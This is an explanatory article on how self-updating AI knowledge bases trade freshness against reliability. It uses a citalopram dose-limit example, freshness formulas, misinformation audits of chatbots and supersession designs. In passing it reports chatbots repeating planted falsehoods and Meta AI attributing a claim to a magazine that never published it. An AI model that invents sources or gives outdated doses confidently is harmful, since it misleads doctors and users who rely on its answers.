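# AI systems that update their own knowledge bases: fresh information against reliable content

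## How an AI system builds and changes its own knowledge base

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns extracted from a very large body of writing. Many AI systems pair such a model with a knowledge base, a store of statements, documents or notes that the system consults when it answers a question or carries out a task. For a long time, people wrote and approved whatever went into these stores. Some systems now search for new information, save it as entries and revise those entries later, often without anyone approving the individual changes.

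Letting an AI system update its own knowledge base can improve freshness, the degree to which the entries match the current world. It also risks drift, a gradual departure from the original vetted content, which a responsible person or body had checked and approved. If the system can make changes faster than people can read them, how can it stay current and still hold content that people have good reason to rely on? Which changes can go in without a person's approval, and under what conditions?

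### Why a model's knowledge stops at a date

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The weights stay fixed after training, so the model has no information about events after the cutoff unless somebody supplies it.

Major updates to large models are rare because continued training is often impractical and new text can damage what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, *LLMLagBench*, 2025). Each model is therefore released with a fixed cutoff, and its knowledge becomes more dated over time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a cutoff of June 2026 for a model that the company released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic will not retire the model before September 2027,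 when its newest knowledge will be about fifteen months old. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026.

A model's knowledge can also become less reliable before its stated cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the points in time where accuracy fell. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose declared cutoff they give as July 2024, accuracy fell in September 2023. For Claude Sonnet 4, it fell in February 2023 and again in December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) had already traced part of the problem to the training text. Web crawls contain many old copies of pages, so the RedPajama models best matched the Wikipedia of 2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy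 from March 2023.

A model's output may not show that its information is old. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for intervention. The EU had set its biological limit at that value in February 2024, about four months after the model's likely cutoff. The model based its answer on older, less protective US thresholds and expressed no uncertainty.

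### Retrieval-augmented generation

The usual remedy is to keep facts outside the weights and give the model the relevant ones when it gets a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method, usually shortened to RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They stored a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia as 21 million 100-word passages. They also showed that replacing the stored text updates what the system can answer, with no retraining.

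Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, describe how RAG typically works today. Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into short chunks. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The vectors go into a database. When a user asks something, the same embedding model converts the question into a vector *q*, and the database returns the *k* chunks whose vectors *c* resemble it most. A common measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

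cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system then puts the highest-scoring chunks in the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In an example from Kim and colleagues, someone asks by what percentage a company's revenue grew from 2023 to 2024. The search returns a sentence giving revenue of $8 million for 2023, another giving $10 million for 2024, and an irrelevant one about the head office in Zurich. The model uses the first two to answer 25%.

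Kim and colleagues point out that if the search misses the relevant chunk, the model cannot compensate, however capable it is. A second weakness is that the formula has no term for truth or date. "The maximum dose is 60 mg" and "the maximum dose is 40 mg" are almost the same sentence, so both should score well against a question about the maximum dose. In *MEMOS*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in law, where plain RAG may cite an outdated regulation and its replacement together without reconciling them.

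### Four ways to supply the knowledge

RAG is a method for reading a knowledge store and doesn't specify who fills it. In the most conservative arrangement, people do. A hospital might load its approved medicines guide and let the system search only that. Someone has reviewed every sentence, and the collection is as current as its last edit.

With live web search, the system searches when a question arrives, puts the results in the prompt and keeps nothing afterwards. A bad page therefore affects only one answer, although the next search may well return it again. Live search doesn't guarantee fresh information. Pęzik and colleagues note that models with search tools can fail to detect that a question depends on the date, or can get incomplete results.

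A system can also write its own stores. Some are agent memory, the notes that an agent (a system that carries out tasks using software tools) keeps from one session to the next. Others resemble a private Wikipedia. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described a widely copied version in *LLM Wiki* (2026). He objected that ordinary RAG accumulates nothing, since the model has to piece the same fragments together again for every question. His design has a folder of raw sources that the model may read but never alter, a set of linked pages that the model writes, and a document of rules for maintaining them. When a new source arrives, the model summarises it and revises the relevant pages. Good answers go back into the wiki as new pages.

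Write-back means storing a system's own answers so that later answers can draw on them. Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, ran four questions through a small system that does this, and it finished with one new summary page and five new facts in its store. One cycle took 81 seconds, against 3.4 for plain RAG. About 15 of the 81 seconds were spent writing to the store after the answer was ready. A user who might have spotted a mistake may therefore have left before the entry exists.

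People supervise these knowledge bases to very different degrees. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and check the updates, but allows for adding them in batches "with less supervision". *SearchWiki* (2026) describes wikis that a model compiles without human involvement. A knowledge base can already be larger than its owner would casually reread. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) studies one person's knowledge base of 709 pages, which a language model maintains continuously.

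The remaining option is to change the model's weights, so that the new fact is held in the model itself rather than in a separate store. This is expensive, and Li and colleagues note that people cannot easily inspect the result.

### One update, step by step

A hypothetical medicines assistant relies on a wiki it wrote itself, which it must update after a real change in drug guidance. In August 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that patients should no longer take more than 40 mg a day of the antidepressant citalopram, because higher doses disturb the heart's electrical activity more. The old label had allowed 60 mg for certain patients (I.M. Matters, 2011, *Daily citalopram dose shouldn't be higher than 40 mg*). The revised label also set a maximum of 20 mg for people over 60 and people with liver impairment, among others. On the morning of the announcement, the assistant's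 citalopram page still gives 60 mg.

The steps below adapt the cycle that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, use to describe how agents handle stored information.

The *notice* step needs a trigger, such as a scheduled check of the FDA's website, an alert, or a user's question that happens to prompt a search. Without one, none of the other steps run. A person can choose which sites the system monitors and how often.

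In the fetch step, the system downloads a document, which might be an FDA notice or a blog post that repeats part of it. A pharmacist could rule out the blog in advance with a source constraint, a rule that sets which sources the system may use to update its knowledge base or how much weight each one gets.

In the extraction step, a language model reduces the document to short statements. The citalopram notice is easy to misread at this step. Its table of heart measurements at 20, 40 and 60 mg a day includes the 60 mg dose that the notice withdraws, and 60 is also the age above which the lower limit applies. A person could check each statement against its source passage, which is quick for one notice but a full-time job for a steady stream of them.

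In the write step, the system saves the statement, ideally with more than its text. Ding and colleagues propose eight fields for each record: the content, the authority behind it, the scope within which it applies, how it may change, where it came from, which decisions it has influenced, what type of item it is (such as evidence or policy) and a timestamp. They write that most memory systems represent only the content explicitly. The scope field matters a lot for citalopram, because the right limit is 40 mg for some patients and 20 mg for others.

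In Ding and colleagues' scheme, a new record stays in quarantine until it passes a check of its authority and origin. The check may be an automatic test, a commit gate, or a pharmacist's signature. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki system with an "Error Book" that logs validation failures to guide repairs. The check is probably the best point for a person to step in, because nobody has relied on the new entry yet.

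*Organise.* The system must also update the other wiki pages that the new limit affects, such as the table of maximum doses and the page on prescribing for older patients. Karpathy estimates that a single source might affect 10 to 15 pages. If the system searches by vector, it must also compute new vectors and update the index. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) points out that this work grows with the collection. A pharmacist who approved the original entry has not seen these page edits and would need to review them separately.

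When a doctor asks for the maximum dose for a 72-year-old woman, the system should retrieve the 20 mg limit, but it may retrieve the 40 mg limit or an old summary that still contains 60 mg. A person can help by testing the system on questions like this before doctors use it.

*Act.* The assistant answers, or fills in an electronic prescription for the doctor to sign. The doctor can catch an error here if the answer comes with its source and date. Ding and colleagues also recommend that the system record which entries it used for the answer, since any later repair depends on that record.

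*Revise.* In March 2012 the FDA clarified its advice on citalopram (Psychiatric News, 2012). It discouraged any dose for patients with certain conditions, but acknowledged that some of them might need the drug and described the caution this required. The 40 mg maximum did not change, so a system that compared only the numbers would have found nothing to update. A careful revision uses supersession, which marks the old entry as replaced but keeps it on record, so a pharmacist could compare the old and new wording.

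Researchers have built less for undoing a bad update than for any other step. Suppose the assistant stored a wrong limit on Monday and somebody found it on Thursday. Restoring the earlier page is easy enough if the wiki keeps a version history, as Karpathy's does. A full rollback also has to deal with the pages that copied the wrong limit and the prescriptions that relied on it, and a person has to call the doctors.

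### Stale, false and misapplied entries

If a doctor asks the assistant about citalopram in September 2011 and it answers 60 mg, this could have happened in two quite different ways.

The entry may be stale, meaning it was once true but no longer is. The system stored it under the old label, and the label changed. Fetching the current label and replacing the entry fixes the problem, provided something prompts the system to look. Until then, as Ding and colleagues warn, an old summary can override fresh evidence simply by ranking higher in the search.

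Or the system may have made a false update, a change that puts a wrong statement into the knowledge base. In that case, it read the FDA's notice in August but took 60 mg from the table of heart measurements and saved that as the new maximum. The text of this entry could be identical to the stale one, but it has a recent date and a link to the FDA. A rule that prefers the newest entry would have corrected the stale entry, but it keeps this one. Checking more often for new documents wouldn't help much either, because the system already has the right document and misread it.

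If the assistant answers 40 mg for the 72-year-old, it may have taken a correct, current entry, with its scope properly recorded, and applied it to a patient the entry doesn't cover. The entry would pass both a freshness check and a comparison with the FDA's notice. The assistant has still broken Ding and colleagues' rule that handling a record may narrow or preserve its scope but must never silently widen it. The difference between this failure and a false update can be small. If a rewrite had shortened the entry to "maximum for all adults: 40 mg", the entry itself would be wrong, and a reviewer could catch the error by checking it against the notice, but catching the misuse of a correct entry requires checking the patient as well.

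## What delay costs and what unreviewed updates cost

If a pharmacist has to approve every change to the citalopram page, few false updates will get through, but the page will still list the outdated 60 mg dose until the pharmacist approves the update from the FDA's notice. Whether fewer false updates justify the delay depends on how quickly the facts change and how often the system gets them wrong, both of which can be roughly estimated.

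### How quickly a copy goes out of date

The mathematics of freshness comes from web search engines, which keep copies of pages that other people change without warning. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina gave a copied item a freshness of 1 while it matches the original and 0 once it doesn't. A database's freshness is the average over its items, so if 15 of 20 entries are current, its freshness is 0.75.

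They assumed that each item changes at random at an average rate λ, regardless of when it last changed (statisticians call this a Poisson process). An item copied at time 0 then still matches the original at time *t* with probability e^(−λ*t*). Suppose a program makes a new copy every *I* days. Integrating e^(−λ*t*) from 0 to *I* and dividing by *I* gives the average freshness:

(1 − e^(−λ*I*)) / (λ*I*)

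The product λ*I* is the average number of changes between refreshes. When it equals 1, freshness is only 0.63, so a system that checks once a week for a fact that changes weekly on average is out of date more than a third of the time. The fact may change twice in some weeks and not at all in others, and each change goes unnoticed until the next check. Raising freshness to 0.8 takes slightly more than two checks per change. Facts that change slowly are much easier to keep current. For example, an entry for a drug label that changes twice a year is current 92% of the time with monthly checks and 98% with weekly ones.

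Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the random-change assumption by visiting about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely fitted the predicted pattern. But daily visits couldn't reveal how often a page changed within a day, and four months was too short to learn much about pages that seldom change. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* mentions the further difficulty that people modify most web pages during US working hours. Random, independent changes are still the most standard assumption in research on web crawling, according to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025). Many facts in a knowledge base fit this assumption less well than web pages do. For example, an election has a known date, so a system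 that checks the next morning will do better than the formula predicts.

Surprisingly, the formula implies that when the number of checks is limited, checking items in proportion to their rate of change gives lower average freshness than checking them all equally often, as Cho and Garcia-Molina proved. Suppose one item changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the program can make only one refresh. If it refreshes the slow item at midday, there is a 50% chance that the item has already changed, in which case the new copy stays current for the remaining half day. The expected gain is a quarter of a day. The same calculation for the fast item gives 1/36 of a day.

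Suppose five items change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and a system can make five refreshes a day in total. The best plan for limiting how many items are out of date at once refreshes them 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 times a day, so it never refreshes the item that changes most often. If the aim is instead to limit how long entries stay out of date, each item gets roughly one refresh a day. A hospital that feared a dose limit staying wrong for months would want the more even plan.

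### How long review can take

The copies Cho and Garcia-Molina studied could be wrong only by being out of date. The following model adds false updates. It uses round numbers for illustration and doesn't describe any particular system.

Two systems follow the same source. One publishes every change at once, and its entries are false with probability *q*. The other sends every change to a reviewer, who takes time *d* and lets through false entries with a smaller probability *r*. At any given moment, the unreviewed entry is right with probability 1 − *q*. The reviewed entry describes the world as it was a time *d* ago, so it is right only if the reviewer approved a correct statement and the fact has not changed since. The probability of that is (1 − *r*)e^(−λ*d*). Review therefore gives fewer wrong entries only when

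*d* < (1/λ) · ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*))

If 5% of unreviewed entries and 1% of reviewed entries are false, the logarithm is about 0.041, so the reviewer can take up to about 4% of the average time between changes. That is 150 days for a fact that changes once a decade, 7.5 days for one that changes twice a year, and 7 hours for one that changes weekly. If the FDA kept revising its citalopram advice about twice a year, the pharmacist would have about a week to review each revision.

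This result does not depend on how often the two systems check the source, provided they check equally often. Infrequent checks multiply both probabilities by the same freshness factor, which cancels.

Counting wrong entries treats them all as equally bad. Let a false entry do *k* times as much harm as a stale one. Review then does less harm when

*d* < −(1/λ) · ln(1 − *k*(*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r*))

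With the same 5% and 1%, the longest worthwhile review times are as follows.

| How often the fact changes | Equal harm | False entry five times as harmful | Stale entry five times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a decade | 150 days | 2.3 years | 30 days |
| Twice a year | 7.5 days | 41 days | 1.5 days |
| Weekly | 7 hours | 38 hours | 1.4 hours |

If a false entry is at least about 25 times as harmful as a stale one, review is worth any delay, because even an entry that is always out of date does less expected harm than one with a 5% chance of being false.

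The harm depends on the mistake, so no single value of *k* fits a whole knowledge base. In the citalopram example, the stale page and the misread notice both give 60 mg, so a patient who follows either is in the same danger. An update that mistakenly changed 40 mg to 400 mg would be far more dangerous than the old limit. But when a regulator warns of a newly discovered danger, the stale entry may be the one that hurts people, and a week's review could be too long.

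### Facts that have not changed

The model treats *q*, the false share, as a fixed property of the system, but *q* also depends on how many of the facts have really changed.

A system that checks its entries for changes will sometimes record a change that never happened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked seven model configurations about control facts, which had not changed. With search, the models answered 97% to 100% of the questions correctly, so an error rate of 1% on unchanged facts is a reasonable guess. Suppose a knowledge base has 1,000 entries, each of which changes once a decade on average, and the system checks them all every month. In a typical month, about 8 entries will need updating. If the system also wrongly updates 1% of the rest, it makes about 10 false updates. More than half of its updates are then false, even if it gets every real change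 right.

If the same entries changed weekly, nearly all of them would need a new value by the end of the month, so the system could make very few mistakes of this kind.

The error rate depends on whether the system corrects its mistakes at the next check. If it rereads the source and corrects them, each false update lasts a month and about 1% of the entries are wrong at any time. If the mistakes persist, after a year the system will have spoiled about 11% of the entries whose facts hadn't changed. That is slightly worse than never updating the knowledge base, which would have left about 9.5% of the entries stale.

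Stable facts are thus the worst candidates for automatic updating, because the system has few real changes to find and even a months-long delay for review does little damage. An owner might let the system update entries on football transfers on its own but lock those on anatomy, unit conversions and the dates of past events.

### What happened when chatbots began to search the web

Live web search gave commercial chatbots fresher information, but it also put material that nobody had reviewed straight into their answers. These chatbots store nothing from a search, so they are not self-updating knowledge bases in the full sense.

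NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, also keeps a catalogue of false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares how ten leading chatbots performed in August 2024 and August 2025. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard's researchers test each claim with a neutral prompt, one that assumes the claim is true, and one that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot can repeat the claim, refute it or decline to answer.

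Between the two audits, refusals fell from 31% of responses to none, and false answers rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard called this a "structural tradeoff". The chatbots no longer cited their knowledge cutoffs or avoided sensitive topics. Instead, they searched the web, which contains a lot of false material, some of which people had planted deliberately.

The headline claim that the false rate nearly doubled is correct as a share of all responses, but a chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a false claim. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts, and about 26% of those answers were false (18 out of every 69). By August 2025, 35% of answers were false, an increase of about a third. Part of that increase may come from the questions the chatbots used to refuse, which were probably harder than average.

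Refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%. A broader fail rate in NewsGuard's (2025) press release, which adds refusals to false answers, fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots therefore got worse by the headline figure and better by the broader rate. A refusal counts as harmless in the first and as equal to a false answer in the second. The chatbots did equally well in both years if a refusal is about 55% as bad as a false answer. Someone asking whether a drug is safe may well prefer a refusal, since it sends them to a pharmacist.

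The average also doesn't show how much the chatbots differed. Axios reports that Claude's share of false answers stayed the same over the year, while Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%. Inflection's chatbot had the highest share in 2025, at 57%. All ten companies had had the chance to adopt search by then, so search alone can't explain the results.

Comparing two single months is also unreliable. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, counted 94 false answers among 330 responses from 11 chatbots in June 2025, or 28%. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives 20% for July, and the figure for August was 35%. The rise from July to August is nearly as large as the rise over the whole year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found a little over 28%. That audit used only ten false claims, so a single claim that every chatbot got wrong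 would add ten points to the rate.

NewsGuard suggests that the July result was good because there were fewer fast-moving events, whereas in June the news had outpaced the fact-checks that chatbots rely on. The most widely repeated falsehood in June was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during Iran's war with Israel. The claim came from people misreading a flight-tracking map. The tracking company and the airline both denied it, but it had been published by *The Telegraph* and by News.com.au, which NewsGuard itself scored 100 out of 100 for reliability. Six days after the claim first appeared, 6 of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact.

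This suggests that the break-even model leaves out a benefit of delay. In the model, delay helps only through the reviewer's work, but with breaking news the evidence itself often improves over a few days, so *q* falls while the system waits. A system that held back new claims about a war for a week might avoid some errors without any reviewer, but not all of them. When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims, several models repeated misinformation even after the charity had published its corrections.

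### A better result in July 2026

The chatbots did much better in the most recent test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot corrected the premise.

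Across the 30 questions, the six most commonly used chatbots in the US debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. NPR counted a response as a debunking only if it opened with a direct and accurate answer, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

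NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, this time counting only outright failures. A page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood, so one sound link among several false ones was enough to pass. The chatbots failed less often than the links, even though this rule favored the search engines by ignoring the chance that a reader would click a false link. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while those from Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of theirs.

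Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and that the questions were not typical of normal use. The second point seems fair, but the people most likely to ask such questions have just seen the false story, and they have the most to lose from a bad answer.

NPR's result does not show a recovery from the 35% of August 2025. NewsGuard's July 2025 audit had also found that chatbots debunked 75% of false claims, even though it included prompts meant to defeat safeguards, which NPR did not use. The two tests also used different claims and sets of chatbots.

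Every question in these audits is about a claim that researchers knew to be false. A chatbot that rejected every claim would get a perfect score, even if it also denied that the FDA had lowered the limit for citalopram. The audits therefore don't measure how often search helps a chatbot accept a true change, or how often its ordinary answers are wrong. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells data that AI companies can use to train their models and add safeguards. Those companies are more likely to buy it if chatbots seem unable to judge sources. In the 2026 experiment, NewsGuard supplied the false narratives and the fact-checks, but NPR did the scoring.

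### Recent facts, with and without search

A model can be much less accurate about recently changed facts when it lacks new information. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company results and clauses on FDA drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3% of open questions correctly without search and 93.5% with it. Search also raised its score on judging whether statements were accurate from 55.7% to 97.5%. All four figures exclude questions the model declined to answer.

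*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) found similar gaps with 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. Taking search away from nine models lowered their scores by 17 to 74.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking dropped the most, from 84.5% to 10%. The models could still guess a few answers. For example, many correctly inferred from the CIA's history that it was the US agency that had struck a Venezuelan dock. The test also avoids questions whose answers might change again, so it measures missing knowledge better than staleness.

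Search helps less on harder questions. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing subjects, many requiring several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, gained only about 2 points. Some of the questions came from FreshQA, an older test of recent facts, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 could answer 72.2% of FreshQA without internet access. A gain measured on questions like these will understate how much search helps with truly new facts.

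Some of the tests' reference answers were also out of date, even though they had been vetted and came from a dataset built to study outdated information. Hu and colleagues traced 86% of the errors they found in them to changes in the world since the answers were written.

The choice of search tool also affects accuracy a good deal, but no one kind of tool is always better. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) found that all five models it tested on FreshQA were most accurate with their makers' built-in search. Zhang and colleagues found the same for GPT-5.2, which scored 90% with OpenAI's search service and 74% with a simple search program they wrote. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with their program and 40% with Anthropic's service.

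Researchers disagree about where the remaining errors come from. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) covers 2,100 questions that Mirac Suzgun and James Zou drew from same-day BBC reporting in six regions and put to six chatbots in February 2026. Over 70% of the wrong answers came from failing to find the right article or finding a different one on the same topic. When a chatbot found a correct source, it nearly always got the answer from it. Hu and colleagues found instead that leading models usually had the evidence they needed and were misled by other documents that contradicted it.

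The two studies probably disagree mostly because they asked different kinds of questions. Suzgun and Zou asked about details in that day's news, such as an exact figure or a named source, which few pages would contain. Hu and colleagues asked about subjects where many versions of the answer had accumulated online. To see which documents lowered accuracy, they gave GPT-5.4 mini fixed sets of pages. It answered 70.8% of questions correctly from the right pages alone and 64.6% when outdated pages were added. Adding pages on related but different questions reduced accuracy to 55.6%. Accuracy fell to 34% when the pages also included invented claims and old claims under new dates, with no web addresses to show their sources. A knowledge base that screens out only old pages would therefore still admit the pages that reduce accuracy more.

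Some failures have a simpler cause, which is that the model doesn't open the pages it finds. Walters and colleagues found that Luna based more than half its answers on search snippets, the few lines of text under each result, without opening a page. In August 2026, they asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. In their controlled tests of seven model configurations, answers from snippets alone were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

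The medicines assistant would do badly if it worked from snippets, because they contained the new information for only 5 of the 62 FDA label changes in the study. In a separate test on sports transfers, Gemma 4 31B endorsed an outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, but in none when the researchers supplied the full page.

These results give a rough idea of *q*. Luna's error rates on changed facts, 2.5% for judging statements and 6.5% for open questions, lie on either side of the 5% used in the break-even model. Error rates were much higher on other kinds of question. The best chatbots Suzgun and Zou tested scored about 95% on multiple-choice questions, but 16 or 17 points lower when they had to answer in their own words, so about 20% of those answers would be wrong. When the researchers made one detail in each question false, accuracy fell further, ranging from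 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4.

At a *q* of 20%, with the reviewer still missing 1%, review is worthwhile if it takes no more than 39 days for a fact that changes twice a year, 36 hours for one that changes weekly, or about five hours for a news story whose facts change daily. The facts that most need fast updates may also be the ones that a system most often gets wrong, in which case *q* would rise with λ. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) labels 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and reports that models find questions harder as the changes become more frequent.

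## Deciding which fact is current

Suppose the medicines assistant reads the FDA's notice correctly and saves a new entry: "The maximum dose of citalopram is 40 mg a day." The old 60 mg entry is still there, and a similarity search is likely to return both, so the model has to choose between them. To give doctors the new limit reliably, the system also has to work out that the new entry replaces the old one.

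### Why similarity doesn't reveal an update

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often search returns an outdated version of a fact. The test uses 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for, taken from the public database Wikidata. Murshed stored every version of each fact and asked for the current one. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, an ordinary embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time and the current version first 46%.

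One remedy would be to compare each new statement with the stored ones as it arrives and replace any it contradicts. The system would then need to tell contradictions from restatements, and similarity scores are almost useless for that. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, calculated the cosine similarity of 98 pairs of statements. The second statement repeated the first in 32 pairs, in similar or different words, and contradicted it in 22. In the rest, it added detail or concerned something new. Restatements had an average similarity of 0.80 and contradictions 0.81. A contradiction can score as high as a restatement because it may change only one number, such as "port 8000" to "port 8080", while rewording a sentence can change most of it.

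Yadav measures the overlap with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen restatement scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of another type. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.59. Even at a very strict threshold of 0.98, only 10 of the 15 pairs that passed were restatements. A gap of 0.01 in a sample this small doesn't establish that contradictions are generally closer than restatements. But restatements weren't clearly closer either, and an automatic rule would need them to be.

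### What a model does with both versions

In Murshed's test, sorting the best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the outdated version was still in the prompt. Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, answered 55.8% of questions correctly from the unsorted results and only 32.9% from the sorted ones. GLM-4.6 improved, but only from 61.1% to 67.7%.

Murshed then isolated the cause with two systems that returned the same top result for every question. One had overwritten the old versions, while the other kept them lower in the results. Qwen2.5 answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the first system and 32.7% with the second. The two systems would have scored the same on a test of only the top result.

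Printing the year beside each statement closed this gap, with Qwen2.5 scoring 98.3% on both systems. A store can therefore keep every version of a fact if the dates are reliable and included in the model's input.

Yet a model may answer with an outdated fact even when the prompt explains how to tell which fact is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones. When the current fact appeared with three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5 7B answered all 74 questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 44.6% when the researchers swapped one unrelated statement for the outdated version of the fact. The larger Qwen3 14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In every new error, the model gave the outdated value.

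The facts in that experiment were invented, and the newer ones often contradicted common knowledge. In one case the newer statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which Pierre Beaumarchais wrote. The models may have given the old value because they had learned it in training. Murshed's models had learned few of the facts beforehand (they got 9% and 24% right without the store), so their training was less likely to interfere with an update. The medicines assistant may be closer to the Figaro case, since a model trained before August 2011 would probably have learned the 60 mg limit. Keeping the old entry out of the prompt is safer for a model like that.

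### Closing the old entry

Yadav's system, MemStrata, does this with a supersession rule that ignores similarity. Applied to citalopram, it would work as follows.

1. A language model reduces the new sentence to a subject, a relation and an object: *the maximum daily dose of citalopram*, *is*, *40 mg*. The subject must not include the value that might change.
2. The system looks for an active entry with the same subject and relation, and finds the one whose object is *60 mg*.
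3. Because the objects differ, the system writes an end date on the old entry, links it to its successor and opens the new one. If the objects had been the same, it would have treated the new sentence as a repetition. If it had found no matching entry, it would have stored the sentence as a new fact.
4. Later searches cover only active entries, so the 60 mg entry never reaches the prompt.

Yadav stresses that the comparison needs no language model, but the first step does, and a mistake there affects everything that follows. Sentences that don't reduce to a single changeable value go to a fallback that does use similarity and a model's judgement.

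MemStrata keeps the closed entries in a ledger with two time axes, a design that database researchers had classified by 1985. One axis records when a fact was true in the world, and the other when the system recorded it. If the assistant didn't read the August 2011 notice until September, a full ledger of this kind would look like this:

| Entry | True in the world | On the system's books as current | Replaced by |
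|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum 60 mg | Until August 2011 | Until September 2011 | The 40 mg entry |
| Maximum 40 mg | From August 2011 | From September 2011 | – |

The two axes give different answers about a prescription written on 1 September. The correct limit that day was 40 mg, but the assistant would have advised 60 mg. Someone investigating the prescription needs both facts, and a store with a single date per entry can't supply them. Yadav didn't test questions about past dates, and the experiments used the order in which statements arrived instead of real dates.

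Those experiments covered 90 small software facts, such as the name of a function or a timeout in a settings file. Each fact had an old and a new version that differed only in the value. The table compares MemStrata with plain RAG. The last two columns give the share of questions that each system answered with the outdated value, first when it could decline to answer and then when it had to answer.

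| What changed | Correct: RAG | Correct: MemStrata | Outdated: RAG | Outdated: MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, mainly function names | 43% | 100% | 10% / 40% | 3% / 3% |
| Settings | 25% | 100% | 5% / 35% | 0% / 0% |
| Software versions | 20% | 100% | 5% / 15% | 0% / 0% |
| Web interfaces | 40% | 95% | 30% / 35% | 0% / 0% |

RAG's accuracy was low largely because it declined to answer. When it had to answer, it got between 63% and 85% right, so the two systems were closer in ability than the first two columns suggest.

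When Yadav removed supersession from the design, average accuracy on the four tests fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as plain RAG. Another version kept supersession but also merged similar entries to save space, and it lost details needed to answer later questions. Its accuracy on 50 unchanging project facts was 62%, compared with 82% for the full system and 86% for RAG. On 30 questions about a long conversation, it scored 13%, while the full system and RAG both scored 30%. The assistant could lose information in the same way if it merged its notes on older patients and on liver impairment into "some patients need a lower dose".

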